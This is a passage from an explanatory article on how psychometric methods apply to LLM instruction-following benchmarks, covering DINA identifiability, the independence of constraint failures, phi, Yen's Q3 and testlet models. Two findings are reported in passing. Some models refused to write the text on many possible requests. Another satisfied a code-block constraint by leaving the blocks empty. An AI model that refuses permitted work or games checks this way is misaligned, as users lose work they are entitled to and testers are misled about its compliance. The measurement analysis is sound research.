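The product $\xi_j$ is 1 if the pupil has every required skill and 0 if any is missing. Skills that the question doesn't require have no effect, because anything to the power of zero counts as 1 here. The slip rate $s_j$ is the chance that a pupil with all the required skills answers wrongly, and the guess rate $g_j$ is the chance that a pupil missing at least one answers correctly. If the jacket question has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, a pupil with both skills gets it right 90% of the time. Everyone else gets it right 20% of the time, whether they lack one skill or both. Similarly, a strict score is the same for one breach as for three.

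Gu and Xu ask when pupils' answers can determine the model's unknowns, which are the slip and guess rates and the share of pupils with each combination of skills. Statisticians call the unknowns identifiable if no two sets of values give the same probabilities for every pattern of answers. If two sets do, no amount of data can distinguish them.

For a known Q-matrix, they prove that the unknowns are identifiable if the test meets three conditions, and not otherwise:

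- For each skill, at least one question requires that skill and no other.
- At least three questions require each skill.
- After one single-skill question per skill is set aside, no two skills appear in exactly the same set of remaining questions.

A test needs single-skill questions. If every question on percentages also requires fractions, a pupil who knows only percentages should fail the same questions as a pupil who knows neither, and adding more questions of this kind won't distinguish them.

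The need for different combinations is less obvious, and Gu and Xu illustrate it by simulating a ten-question test of two skills. One question requires only the first skill, one only the second, and eight require both. They generated answers from 100,000 test-takers and found two sets of estimates that fitted the data equally well. In one set, the guess rates on the two single-skill questions were both about 20%, and in the other they were 32% and 5%.

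If the Q-matrix is also unknown, a test of $M$ skills needs at least $M+\lceil\log_2 M\rceil+1$ questions, according to *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018). That is 26 questions for 20 skills, and a real test would need many more to give precise estimates.

### What carries over to benchmarks

If every request includes the same three norms and a benchmark reports only whether each whole response passed, readers can't tell Model C from Model D. They could if some requests included only the dose rule. Such a benchmark should include requests that test each norm alone, use each norm in several requests, and avoid always pairing the same two norms.

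Testers using a benchmark such as IFEval already have a verdict on every constraint, so they can publish the compliance rate for each one without writing new requests. Single-norm requests matter more for agent tests where the verdict comes from the final result. If an airline agent in τ-bench leaves the wrong entry in the database, testers may not be able to tell from that entry which policy the agent misapplied.

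Researchers have begun to apply cognitive diagnosis to language models. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 models on 903 hard mathematics questions, sorted into 28 groups by the skills involved. The proof that their estimates converge on the truth still requires a minimum share of single-skill questions, which many existing benchmarks may not have. *SkillEval* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to list two to four skills for each question in its data, and the average was 2.9.

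The analogy between norms and skills is loose, though. DINA assumes that a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it. If a model keeps a norm 90% of the time, DINA would probably count the norm as mastered and attribute the other 10% to slips. Because DINA assigns slip rates to questions rather than test-takers, it would treat the model's failure rate on the dose rule as noise in the test, even though that rate is what a tester wants to measure for a safety norm.

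DINA also needs many test-takers, while a pharmacy may be testing only one assistant. DINA further assumes that, given a pupil's skills, the answers to different questions are independent. Testlet models relax this assumption.

If each norm has a rate instead of a fixed state, single-norm requests aren't always necessary. Suppose a benchmark tests three norms in pairs and gets strict scores $S_{12}$, $S_{13}$ and $S_{23}$. If the failures are independent, then

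$$p_1=\sqrt{\frac{S_{12}\,S_{13}}{S_{23}}}.$$

If the dose rule is norm 1, Model C's three pairs would score 70%, 70% and 100%, and the formula gives the correct 70%. Model D's pairs would each score 80%, and the formula gives 89.4% instead of 90% because the model's failures aren't independent. The error could be much larger when failures often coincide. The formula also assumes that a norm's rate is the same whichever other norm it is paired with.

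That assumption points to the most serious difference from school tests. In DINA, a pupil who can do percentages keeps that skill when a question also involves fractions. But Harada and colleagues found that a model can almost always follow a rule on its own and almost never follow it alongside five others. Requests with one norm therefore measure compliance under the easiest conditions, so a benchmark also needs a separate verdict on each norm in requests with as many norms as the model will handle in use.

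### MOSAIC

MOSAIC, the benchmark that Purpura and colleagues built at the US bank Capital One, comes close to this. Each request is for a marketing email, a product review, an FAQ entry or an internal memo about one of eight products, with 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. The constraints include formatting rules, required and banned keywords, limits on sentence length, and a ban on superlatives without evidence. From more than 765,000 possible requests, the researchers chose 4,000 in which each constraint appears about equally often at every list length and, as far as possible, at every position in the list.

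The paper reports three kinds of result that a strict score leaves out. Single-constraint compliance is the share of responses that keep a given constraint when the request includes it. Pairwise compliance is the share that keep both constraints in a given pair, and position-based compliance is the share that keep the constraint at a given position in the list. The abstract mentions five models, but the results cover seven.

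In the single-constraint results, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are a real pair like Models C and D. Their average compliance rates over all 21 constraints are almost the same, and so are the products of each model's 21 rates.

| Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the banned keywords | 80.9% | 99.6% |
| Include the variable for the recipient's first name | 83.9% | 99.4% |
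| Give evidence for every claim | 79.6% | 93.3% |
| Organise the text into lists with dashes | 98.6% | 66.3% |
| Reach a set level of reading ease | 80.5% | 60.2% |
| **Average of all 21 constraints** | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| **Product of all 21 rates** | 18% | 17% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the check for forbidden words about once in 250 responses, while Llama 3.3 70B failed it about once in five. A company that has to keep certain words out of its emails would therefore much prefer Claude, but a company that needs dashed lists would prefer Llama.

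These rates also show that the averages only loosely limit the strict score. If every request carried all 21 constraints and the rates stayed the same, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strict score could be anywhere from 0% to 60.2%. Llama 3.3 70B's could be from 0% to 69.0%, which is its rate for avoiding unsupported superlatives.

A single weak constraint can largely determine a strict score. DeepSeek-R1 8B organised its text into dashed lists in only 7% of the requests that required them, so it could fully satisfy at most 7% of those requests. Since each constraint appears in about half of MOSAIC's requests, that one weakness would limit the model's overall strict score to about 53%. Someone who never asks for dashed lists would learn very little from such a score.

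Meeting one constraint can make another harder to meet. In five of the seven models, Purpura and colleagues found a negative correlation, between −0.28 and −0.34, between reaching the set reading level and using the required keywords. They attribute this to the keywords often being complex and making the text harder to read. Other constraints tend to be met or missed together. For Mixtral, having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language had a correlation of 0.58.

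The order of the constraints also mattered. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were better at following constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with later ones. These comparisons don't separate a constraint's position from the length of the list, because only a list of 20 has a twentieth constraint, and nearly all the models did worse with more than 15 constraints. Gemini and Claude did much worse at position 20, but this drop may partly reflect list length, and it is based on about 200 responses per model.

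MOSAIC doesn't publish a strict score, so readers can't check how far the true strict scores differ from the products in the table. Its "prompt-level accuracy" has the same name as IFEval's strict score, but it measures the share of constraints kept within each response.

The single-constraint rates are lenient because many of MOSAIC's checks produce a score between 0 and 1 and count 0.5 or higher as a pass. For banned keywords, the score is the share of banned words that the response leaves out, so a response that uses one of two banned words still passes. The pass rate for a prohibition like this is therefore an upper limit on how often the model fully obeyed it.

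## Do constraints in the same response fail independently?

If constraints in the same response failed independently, a pharmacy could multiply the compliance rates of its rules to get its assistant's strict score. Some benchmark papers assume independence. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark for coding models, attributes the steep fall in its strict scores to the probability of following every instruction, which shrinks multiplicatively with each one added.

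Two studies from 2026 have enough data to check whether constraints fail independently. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) concludes that failures are nearly independent. Xu and colleagues found that all 14 of their models scored higher than independent failures would predict. Vasileva's own scores are also far above that prediction, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

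### Phi

Phi measures how far two yes-or-no results go together. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to 1s and 0s. If a model keeps constraint A with probability $p_A$, constraint B with probability $p_B$, and both with probability $p_{AB}$, then

$$\varphi=\frac{p_{AB}-p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}.$$

The numerator of phi is the actual strict score on the two constraints minus the score expected if failures were independent. Phi is zero if failures are independent and positive if they tend to coincide.

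Suppose the pharmacy's assistant breaks the dose rule in 10 of 100 replies and the language rule in 10 of the same 100. If one reply breaks both rules, as chance would predict, phi is 0. Phi is 0.44 if five replies break both, and 1 if the same ten replies break both. If no reply breaks both, phi is only −0.11, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance anyway.

### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

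In Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, models write a short text under 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. The constraints include an exact word count, a forbidden letter, sentences in alphabetical order and a table of a given size. Programs check all of them. Fifteen models answered 4,527 requests. The scores below leave out 444 requests that were impossible by design.

| Constraints in the request | Per-constraint score | Strict score |
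|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

For each of 601 pairs of constraint types, Vasileva calculated the phi coefficient within each model, allowing for the number of constraints, and took the median over the models. The mean of these medians is 0.067, and 54% of them are within 0.05 of zero.

A few pairs have a phi near 0.5, usually because both checks depend on the same feature of the text. For example, one constraint fixes the number of sentences, and another requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a five-letter word. A response with six sentences may fail both, and the phi for this pair is 0.501. Two constraints on the numbers in a text have a phi of 0.490.

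Vasileva concludes from these results that strict scores fall sharply because many rates below 1 have a product close to zero, even if no constraint interferes with any other.

### The prediction at eight constraints

If constraints failed independently, the models would have scored much lower than they did. With eight constraints, the per-constraint score is 40.7%, and 0.407 to the eighth power is about 0.08%, or one response in 1,300. The strict score is 5.7%, roughly 75 times as high.

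Pooling strong and weak models explains some of the gap. Suppose each request has eight constraints, and one model keeps each constraint 80% of the time while another never keeps any. Their average rate is 40%, which predicts a strict score of 0.07%. But the strong model passes 17% of requests, so the average strict score is over 8%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar effect with repeated attempts. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase, but the average over easy and hard problems can shrink much more slowly.

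Vasileva publishes each model's per-constraint score at each number of constraints. Raising each model's score to the eighth power before averaging, which accounts for differences between models, increases the prediction from 0.08% to about 1.5%, still well short of 5.7%. Three quarters of the 1.5% comes from GPT-5.5.

Comparing scores within a single model avoids the problem of pooling. Vasileva reports the smallest number of constraints at which each model's strict score drops below 50%. For GPT-5.5 that number is seven, so it must have scored at least 50% with six.

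| Model | Constraints | Per-constraint score | Independence prediction | Actual strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 85.8% | 39.9% | at least 50% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 5 | 80.2% | 33.2% | at least 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 71.7% | 36.9% | at least 50% |

A random mixture of easy and hard constraints doesn't explain the rest, because it makes the strict score lower than the average rate would predict. If a model always keeps one constraint and keeps another half the time, its average rate is 75%. It passes only 50% of requests that contain both, which is less than 0.75 squared, or 56%. More generally, suppose each constraint has a fixed rate, failures are independent, and every set of $k$ different constraints is equally likely. Then, by Maclaurin's inequality, the average strict score can't exceed the $k$-th power of the average rate.

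Differences in difficulty can raise the strict score above the prediction only if some whole requests are harder than others, for instance because easy constraints tend to appear together or a hard topic makes every constraint harder. Vasileva's sets of constraints aren't quite random, because the program that built them rejected combinations no text could satisfy. But the easy, medium and hard thirds of the requests all fell to about the same level by five or six constraints, so the mix of constraints probably isn't the main cause.

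### When a whole response fails

Some responses may also fail nearly every constraint at once. If GPT-5.5 failed every constraint in 4.4% of its six-constraint responses, and met each constraint independently about 90% of the time in the rest, its strict score would reach 50%.

Refusals are failures of this kind, because a refusal might satisfy a ban on digits but will break most other constraints. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to write the text in about half of the possible requests that they failed, and GPT-5.5 did so in 17%.

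Missing answer markers can have the same effect. Models had to put their final text between two markers. If the markers were missing, the program graded the whole output, which could include the model's reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers in only 47% of its responses. It ranked third of the 15 models on the strict score, at 39.4%, but eleventh on the per-constraint score, at 42.1%. Vasileva explains that its unmarked responses tended to fail many constraints together, while its clean answers tended to pass all of them.

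Pooling all the verdicts also contributes to this reversal because it gives more weight to long lists, where Gemini did worst. If each number of constraints had equal weight, Gemini's per-constraint average would be 46.5%, placing it ninth. DeepSeek V4 Pro's two overall scores are both 22.4%, but this doesn't mean it kept either all or none of the constraints in each response. On requests with eight constraints, it still kept 12.1% of the constraints.

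To separate difficult requests from dependence within a response, a tester would have to sample each request many times. If $p_{rj}$ is the compliance rate for constraint $j$ on request $r$, $q$ is the average of these rates, and $R$ is the number of requests, each with $k$ constraints, then

$$S-q^k=\underbrace{\Big(S-\frac1R\sum_{r}\prod_{j}p_{rj}\Big)}_{\text{dependence within responses}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac1R\sum_{r}\prod_{j}p_{rj}-q^k\Big)}_{\text{differences between requests}}.$$

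Vasileva's main results can't provide these rates because they include only one response per model and request. In a smaller experiment, three models each made five attempts per request. Counting the best of the five raised strict scores by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have raised them by 51 to 54. Models evidently tend to fail the same requests again, but that could be because the whole request is hard or because a single constraint in it is.

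### The surplus at one constraint

Vasileva also compares strict scores with an independence baseline. The results look odd because the models score 26.4 points above the baseline on requests with one constraint, where the gap should be zero.

The baseline apparently uses each constraint's average rate over all requests, regardless of how many constraints they contain. For requests with one constraint, the baseline must be about 70.7 − 26.4 = 44.3%, which is close to the overall per-constraint score of 42.8%. The 26.4-point surplus therefore reflects how much easier a constraint is on its own than alongside others, and isn't evidence of dependence. Vasileva also calls it a base-rate artefact.

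The surplus shrinks to 1.0 point at twelve constraints, which Vasileva interprets as approximate independence. But the baseline is too high for these requests, because models satisfy only 29.2% of their constraints. Raising each model's own compliance rate at twelve constraints to the twelfth power gives an average predicted strict score of about 0.004%, whereas the actual score is 1.4%. The program rejected about 98% of the twelve-constraint combinations it drew, so these requests are an unusual selection, but the figures are hard to reconcile with independence.

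### Why a small phi still matters

A phi of 0.067 has little effect on the strict score with two norms but a large effect with 20. If a model keeps each of two norms 95% of the time, this phi raises the strict score from 90.3% under independence to 90.6%. With 20 such norms, the score would be 35.8% under independence. It is about 52% if each response has its own underlying compliance rate and those rates follow a beta distribution (a standard smooth curve between 0 and 1) that gives every pair a phi of 0.067. The gap is larger because 20 norms form 190 pairs, whose small associations add up.

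Figures for every pair of constraints don't determine the strict score, as with the three agents in the previous section. Each row below describes an imaginary model that gets eight constraints per request and keeps 40.7% of them overall.

| Pattern of responses | Phi for every pair | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0 | 0.08% |
| 8.9% of responses fail everything, and the rest keep each constraint 44.7% of the time | 0.067 | 0.14% |
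| Each response has its own rate, following a beta distribution | 0.067 | 0.48% |
| 4.4% of responses keep everything, and the rest keep each constraint 38.0% of the time | 0.067 | 4.4% |

Neuroscientists see this problem in recordings of nerve cells. In *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, Leen and Shea-Brown (2015) simulated cells that receive the same fluctuating input. The shared input made groups of cells fire together in ways that couldn't be predicted from the correlations between pairs. Something that affects a whole response, such as a refusal, could make its constraints fail together in a similar way.

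Phi's maximum is also low when one constraint is much harder than the other. On requests with at least eight constraints, the models in Vasileva's study avoided a forbidden word 87.4% of the time, but correctly stated their word count only 7.6% of the time. At those rates, phi can't exceed about 0.11, even if every response that states its word count correctly also avoids the word. A phi of 0.067 would be more than half the maximum for such a pair.

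The median over models can also hide dependence. If seven of the 15 models often failed every constraint in a response and the other eight never did, the median phi could still be near zero.

### COMPLEXIF

Xu and colleagues tested fewer constraints, at most three per task, in the program-graded part of their benchmark. The table averages their results over 14 models. The independence prediction uses each model's own per-constraint score.

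| Constraints | Tasks | Per-constraint score | Independence prediction | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1% | 17.2% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 215 | 37.6% | 6.2% | 12.5% |

Each added constraint leaves about 61% of the previous strict score. Independent failures would also give a fairly steady ratio, but a lower one, about equal to the per-constraint pass rate of 33–40%. Even after accounting for the rise in that rate at two constraints, the score predicted under independence falls to 51% and then 36% of its previous value.

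With two constraints, the excess corresponds to a phi of roughly 0.15, about twice Vasileva's average. With three, the actual strict score is double the prediction.

Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to tasks that make every constraint in them hard to meet. They point out that, of the 1,168 tasks in one analysis, 36% were solved by no model and 4% by every model. But a single constraint can also make every model fail a task. One constraint requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models never met it. A task like that counts as hard even if its other constraints are no more likely to fail than usual.

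How the researchers chose tasks may also have affected these figures. A strong model wrote up to eight final responses to each candidate task, and the researchers kept the task only if at least one response met every constraint. This filter removes more tasks as the number of constraints grows.

Suppose half of all constraints are easy and the model keeps them 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and it keeps them 10% of the time. A task passes the filter if at least one of eight attempts keeps every constraint. A task whose only constraint is hard has a 57% chance of passing, but a task with two hard constraints has only an 8% chance if failures are independent. After filtering, the model keeps 61% of the constraints in single-constraint tasks and 67% in two-constraint tasks, although no constraint has become easier. This may partly explain why the per-constraint score in COMPLEXIF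 rises when a second constraint is added. It also means that the flat rates aren't strong evidence that constraints don't make each other harder to keep.

In this example, the filter raises the per-constraint score, but the strict score is 42%, below the 45% that independence predicts. However, the filter is also more likely to keep tasks in which constraints succeed or fail together. If a model meets two hard constraints in the same 10% of its attempts, the task has a 57% chance of passing the filter, compared with 8% if it meets each in 10% of attempts independently. If the model can never meet both at once, the filter always removes the task.

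The other part of COMPLEXIF, with requirements such as a tone or an audience, gives similar results. It has 236 tasks with 10 to 14 requirements each, and the models met 89% of the individual requirements. If requirements failed independently, the average strict score would be about 26%, but it was 42%. For each response, the judges made a single pass to mark all the requirements that programs couldn't check, which may have made their verdicts more alike.

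### Constraints that get in each other's way

Some constraints conflict, which can push strict scores below the prediction. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a limit of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the other 216, they report that about 12% failed together significantly more often than the separate rates predicted. That estimate is shaky, since it lies just outside its confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, and they acknowledge that the count depends on the significance test. But some conflicts are clear. For example, a model never gave exactly five bullet points and included a section headed "Assumptions" in the same response, although a response can do both.

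One choice can create both kinds of dependence. In one of their examples, GPT-5-mini had to follow eight instructions, including one to answer in JSON, a format for data that other programs read. It answered in valid JSON, which broke four of the other instructions, including those for a heading and a closing summary line. So the JSON instruction conflicts with those four, and the four tend to fail together.

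Vasileva found only one pair with a phi below −0.05, but most of the obvious conflicts never reached the models because the program rejected about 82% of eight-constraint combinations as incompatible. Anand and Chattaraj kept such combinations because real users don't screen their requests. In *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests instruction following on videos, meeting other constraints can depend on choosing the right branch of a conditional request, similar to the dependencies in ComplexBench.

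Phi also can't detect when adding constraints makes all of them harder to meet. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints when each was the only one, and 53.0% when there were twelve. Phi could be zero despite this large drop, because it only compares responses with the same number of constraints. Measuring strict scores at several list lengths avoids the problem. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, using only the number of instructions. It predicted strict scores for new combinations with an error of about 10%.

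Dependence between constraints can be much stronger than in either of the two main studies. For DeepSeek-R1 8B, Purpura and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language. These two requirements are so close in meaning that scoring both may add little to scoring one.

Success at one step can also make the next one easier. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of AI models have to work out how to communicate before they can cut the right wires. They succeeded 79% of the time when the task needed one cut. If cuts were independent, they would have succeeded 31% of the time when it needed five. They succeeded 52% of the time, because a team that has made its first cut can reuse the same procedure.

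An earlier version of the study, which Vasileva summarised for the ICML 2026 conference, also had ten vision models choose items from computer-generated scenes under up to eight constraints. Phi was extreme, at 0.89, and a single factor, how accurately a model perceived the scene, explained 87.9% of the variation in shared failures. A model that meets each of two constraints half the time gets a strict score of 47% if phi is 0.89, compared with 25% if failures are independent. The scores of models that perceived the scene accurately barely fell as the number of constraints grew.

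### Do constraints interfere with the task itself?

A response can keep every constraint and still get the task wrong. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested whether adding constraints makes this more likely. For each problem that a model had already solved, they wrote five constraints based on features of its successful answer, such as its length, its style or a word it contained. The model then had to solve the problem again under these constraints. SustainScore is the share of these problems that the model still gets right.

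Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of 21 models, averaging 91.4% over mathematics, programming and questions that combine several facts. GPT-4.1 mini met 90.9% of the individual constraints on IFEval, but solved only 50.8% of its programming problems a second time. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 1 to 16 required keywords, eight models met over 94% of the keyword constraints on average, but only 84% of their answers were correct.

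Some of this loss would occur without the constraints, because a model may fail a problem it has solved before. Qi and colleagues also gave six models longer versions of the mathematics problems without constraints. On average, the models solved 94.6% of these, compared with 89.4% of the problems with constraints, so about half of the loss in mathematics occurred even without constraints. There is no such comparison for programming, where the losses were largest.

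Qi and colleagues inspected 50 failures by hand and found both faulty reasoning and correct solutions in the wrong form, for instance with a unit missing. They also found that models' attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers than in successful ones. This is consistent with the constraints distracting the models, but attention to the instructions might also rise when a model is already doing badly on a problem.

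Vasileva's benchmark doesn't grade content, so a model can pass by doing very little. One constraint asks for a given number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the responses that met it, the blocks were empty. The pharmacy should therefore check whether its assistant refers parents correctly in the same replies that it checks for length and jargon. If it tests referrals without the other rules, it may well overestimate how often the assistant gets them right.

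## What does research on testlets say about checks that share one response?

Psychometricians have methods for detecting and modeling dependence among the questions in a testlet, such as those on one reading passage, and for estimating how much it exaggerates a score's precision. Most of these methods also apply to AI responses with many constraints, though some need more test-takers than AI benchmarks usually have.

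### Local independence

Item response theory is a family of models that predict whether a test-taker will pass an item. The simplest is the Rasch model:

$$P(x_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if test-taker $i$ passes item $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\theta_i$ is the test-taker's ability, and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, in units called logits. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes 50% of the time, and one whose ability is one logit higher passes 73% of the time.

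Until recently, all such models also assumed local independence. As Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, in *Testlet Response Theory and Its Applications*, define it, a test-taker's result on an item depends only on ability and the item's characteristics, so knowing the result on another item adds no information. The probability of a whole set of results is then a product:

$$P(x_{i1},\dots,x_{iK}\mid\theta_i)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}P(x_{ij}\mid\theta_i).$$

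Local independence requires results on different questions to be uncorrelated only among pupils of the same ability. They can still be correlated across the whole group, because strong pupils tend to get more questions right than weak pupils.

A shared passage breaks this assumption. If the passage is about beekeeping, a pupil who grew up with bees will probably do better on all its questions than an equally good reader who didn't. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* lists knowledge of a passage's subject and interest in it as typical causes of this.

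### From single questions to testlets

The US military avoided the problem in the computerised version of its entrance test by asking only one question per passage. This wasted a lot of reading time, so the test's developers shortened the passages. According to Wainer and colleagues, the developers found that the test with shorter passages measured vocabulary more and comprehension less. The Educational Testing Service, which produces many American admissions tests, instead limited each passage to four to six questions and assumed the answers were independent. The assumption was accurate enough for many of its tests, but became less adequate as people began to use scores to make finer distinctions.

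In 1987, Wainer and Kiely proposed building tests from testlets instead of single items. Wainer and Lewis (1989) write in *Toward a Psychometrics for Testlets* that testlets were originally meant to solve problems with tests assembled by an algorithm, and that other researchers soon found further uses for them.

Ignoring testlets can make a test look more reliable than it is. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests IRT*, calculated the score reliability of two reading tests, each made of four testlets, and found that the traditional figures were "substantial overestimates".

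A hypothetical test shows how much treating questions as separate can overstate reliability. Suppose the test has four passages with seven questions each, and results on two questions have a correlation of 0.25 if they share a passage and 0.15 if they don't. The standard reliability coefficient is 0.85 when calculated from the 28 separate questions, but 0.74 when calculated from the four passage totals. The second figure is the right one for predicting how consistently pupils would score on new passages, so about 26% of the variation in scores is error, not 15%.

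Lawrence (1995), in *Estimating Reliability for Tests Composed of Item Sets*, checked this kind of correction on the verbal part of the SAT, a US college entrance test. Reliability estimates based on two parallel forms were lower than the usual estimates, which are based on the consistency of single questions. Estimates from the covariances among larger parts of the test were close to the parallel-form estimates, which supports treating related questions as a unit.

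The 1994 revision of the SAT put much more emphasis on questions about passages. In *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?* (1998), a report on work they first published in 1996, Wainer and Thissen discuss what would follow if this change lowered the test's reliability. They also compare the SAT with a law school admission test and TOEFL (a test of English as a foreign language), whose testlets differ in size.

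The overestimate can be small for a long test. In *How Reliable is the TOEFL Test?*, Wainer and Lukhele (1997) found that modelling the dependence changed the estimated reliability of the whole TOEFL very little, but changed that of its sections more. This may be because passage effects average out over a longer test. With 20 passages instead of four, the invented test would have a reliability of 0.94, and the calculation from single questions would give 0.96.

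A benchmark with thousands of responses could therefore have almost the same reliability coefficient under either calculation, but the single-question calculation would still make its margins of error too narrow. In the invented test, the true error variance is about 1.7 times the single-question estimate, whether there are four passages or 20.

### Yen's Q3

The usual test for local dependence is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It measures whether scores on two items are still correlated after the model has accounted for ability.

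1. Fit an item response model and estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty.
2. Calculate the predicted probability $P_{ij}$ that test-taker $i$ passes item $j$.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual result to get the residual, $d_{ij}=x_{ij}-P_{ij}$.
4. For each pair of items, calculate the correlation between their residuals over all test-takers. This correlation is Q3.

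Suppose 32 AI models each write one reply to the same request, and a tester checks it for length and jargon. The fitted statistical model gives 16 weak models a 25% chance of passing each check and 16 strong models a 75% chance. A weak model that passes a check has a residual of 0.75, and one that fails has a residual of −0.25. For strong models, the residuals are 0.25 and −0.75. The table shows two possible sets of results with the same pass rates.

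| Result | Without local dependence: weak | Without local dependence: strong | With local dependence: weak | With local dependence: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both checks | 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Passes only the length check | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Passes only the jargon check | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fails both checks | 9 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| **Phi over all 32 models** | 0.25 | | 0.50 | |
| **Q3** | 0 | | 0.33 | |

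In the first set, phi is positive only because strong models tend to pass both checks and weak models tend to fail both. Q3, which removes that effect, is zero. In the second set, models of equal strength also tend to pass both checks or fail both, and Q3 is 0.33.

With real data, Q3 is usually slightly negative even without dependence. Each person's ability is estimated from the same answers, so doing better than predicted on one item has to go with doing worse than predicted on others. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes Yen's approximation for the expected value, $-1/(n-1)$ for a test with $n$ items.

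Researchers often treat a Q3 above 0.20 as a warning sign, but the value should be compared with the average Q3 across all pairs of items. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version* of a nicotine addiction checklist reports a highest value of 0.196 and concludes that local independence holds. With ten items, the expected value is about −0.11, so the pair with the highest value could be about 0.3 above the average. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* applies a rule from simulations by Christensen and colleagues that flags any pair more than 0.2 above the average. That rule would probably flag the checklist pair.

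### Scoring a testlet as one item

One remedy is to add up the results in each testlet and treat the total as a single item with several score levels. The pharmacy's four checks on a reply would become one item scored from 0 to 4. In the partial credit model, a standard choice for such items, the probability that test-taker $i$ gets a total of $x$ on testlet $t$ is

$$P(X_{it}=x)=\frac{\exp\sum_{k=1}^{x}(\theta_i-\delta_{tk})}{\sum_{h=0}^{m}\exp\sum_{k=1}^{h}(\theta_i-\delta_{tk})}.$$

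Here $m$ is the number of checks in the testlet, and $\delta_{tk}$ is the difficulty of the step from a total of $k-1$ to a total of $k$. A sum with no terms counts as zero.

These step difficulties can account for checks that pass or fail together. If a model's ability and all four step difficulties are zero, each total from 0 to 4 has a 20% chance. Four independent checks with a 50% pass rate would have only a 6% chance of all passing and the same chance of all failing.

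Baghaei (2008), in *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures*, analysed the same test with and without this remedy. In the test, 160 people completed damaged words in four passages, each with 25 gaps. The ability estimates covered a range of 5.3 logits when he treated the 100 gaps as separate items, and 4.5 logits when he treated each passage as one item. The order of the test-takers hardly changed, but with a hypothetical pass mark at 1 logit, four people would have passed under the first analysis and failed under the second.

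A testlet's total score doesn't show the result on each item. *A Motivational-Developmental Free Response Assessment Through a Bifactor Lens* notes that researchers then can't assess each item separately, and that ability estimates may become less accurate. In the pharmacy example, a reply that states a dose and a reply of 90 words would both score 3 out of 4.

### Adding a term for the test-taker and the testlet

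The other remedy keeps every item and adds a term to the model. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, use this version of the testlet response model:

$$P(x_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(\theta_i-b_j+u_{i,t(j)}\big).$$

As before, $\theta_i$ is the test-taker's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. The testlet containing item $j$ is $t(j)$, and $u_{i,t(j)}$ is how much better or worse test-taker $i$ does on that testlet than ability and difficulty would predict. The pupil who grew up with bees has a positive $u$ on the beekeeping passage. If every $u$ is zero, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. The more the values of $u$ vary, the stronger the dependence within testlets.

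Suppose a model's ability is one logit above the difficulty of every check, and its $u$ is +1 on half its responses and −1 on the rest. It passes each check 88% of the time on the good responses and 50% of the time on the bad ones, or 69% overall. With seven checks per response, the independence prediction for its strict score is about 7%, but the actual score is 21% because the good responses often pass all seven.

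In a bifactor model, each item can respond to the testlet effect to a different extent:

$$P(x_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j\theta_i+c_j s_{i,t(j)}-d_j\big).$$

The slope $a_j$ is the item's sensitivity to general ability, and $c_j$ is its sensitivity to the testlet effect $s_{i,t(j)}$. The constant $d_j$ sets how hard the item is. *Joint Testlet Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Paired Local Item Dependence*, citing DeMars, describes the testlet response model as a bifactor model. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* explains more specifically that it is the special case in which $c_j$ is proportional to $a_j$ within each testlet.

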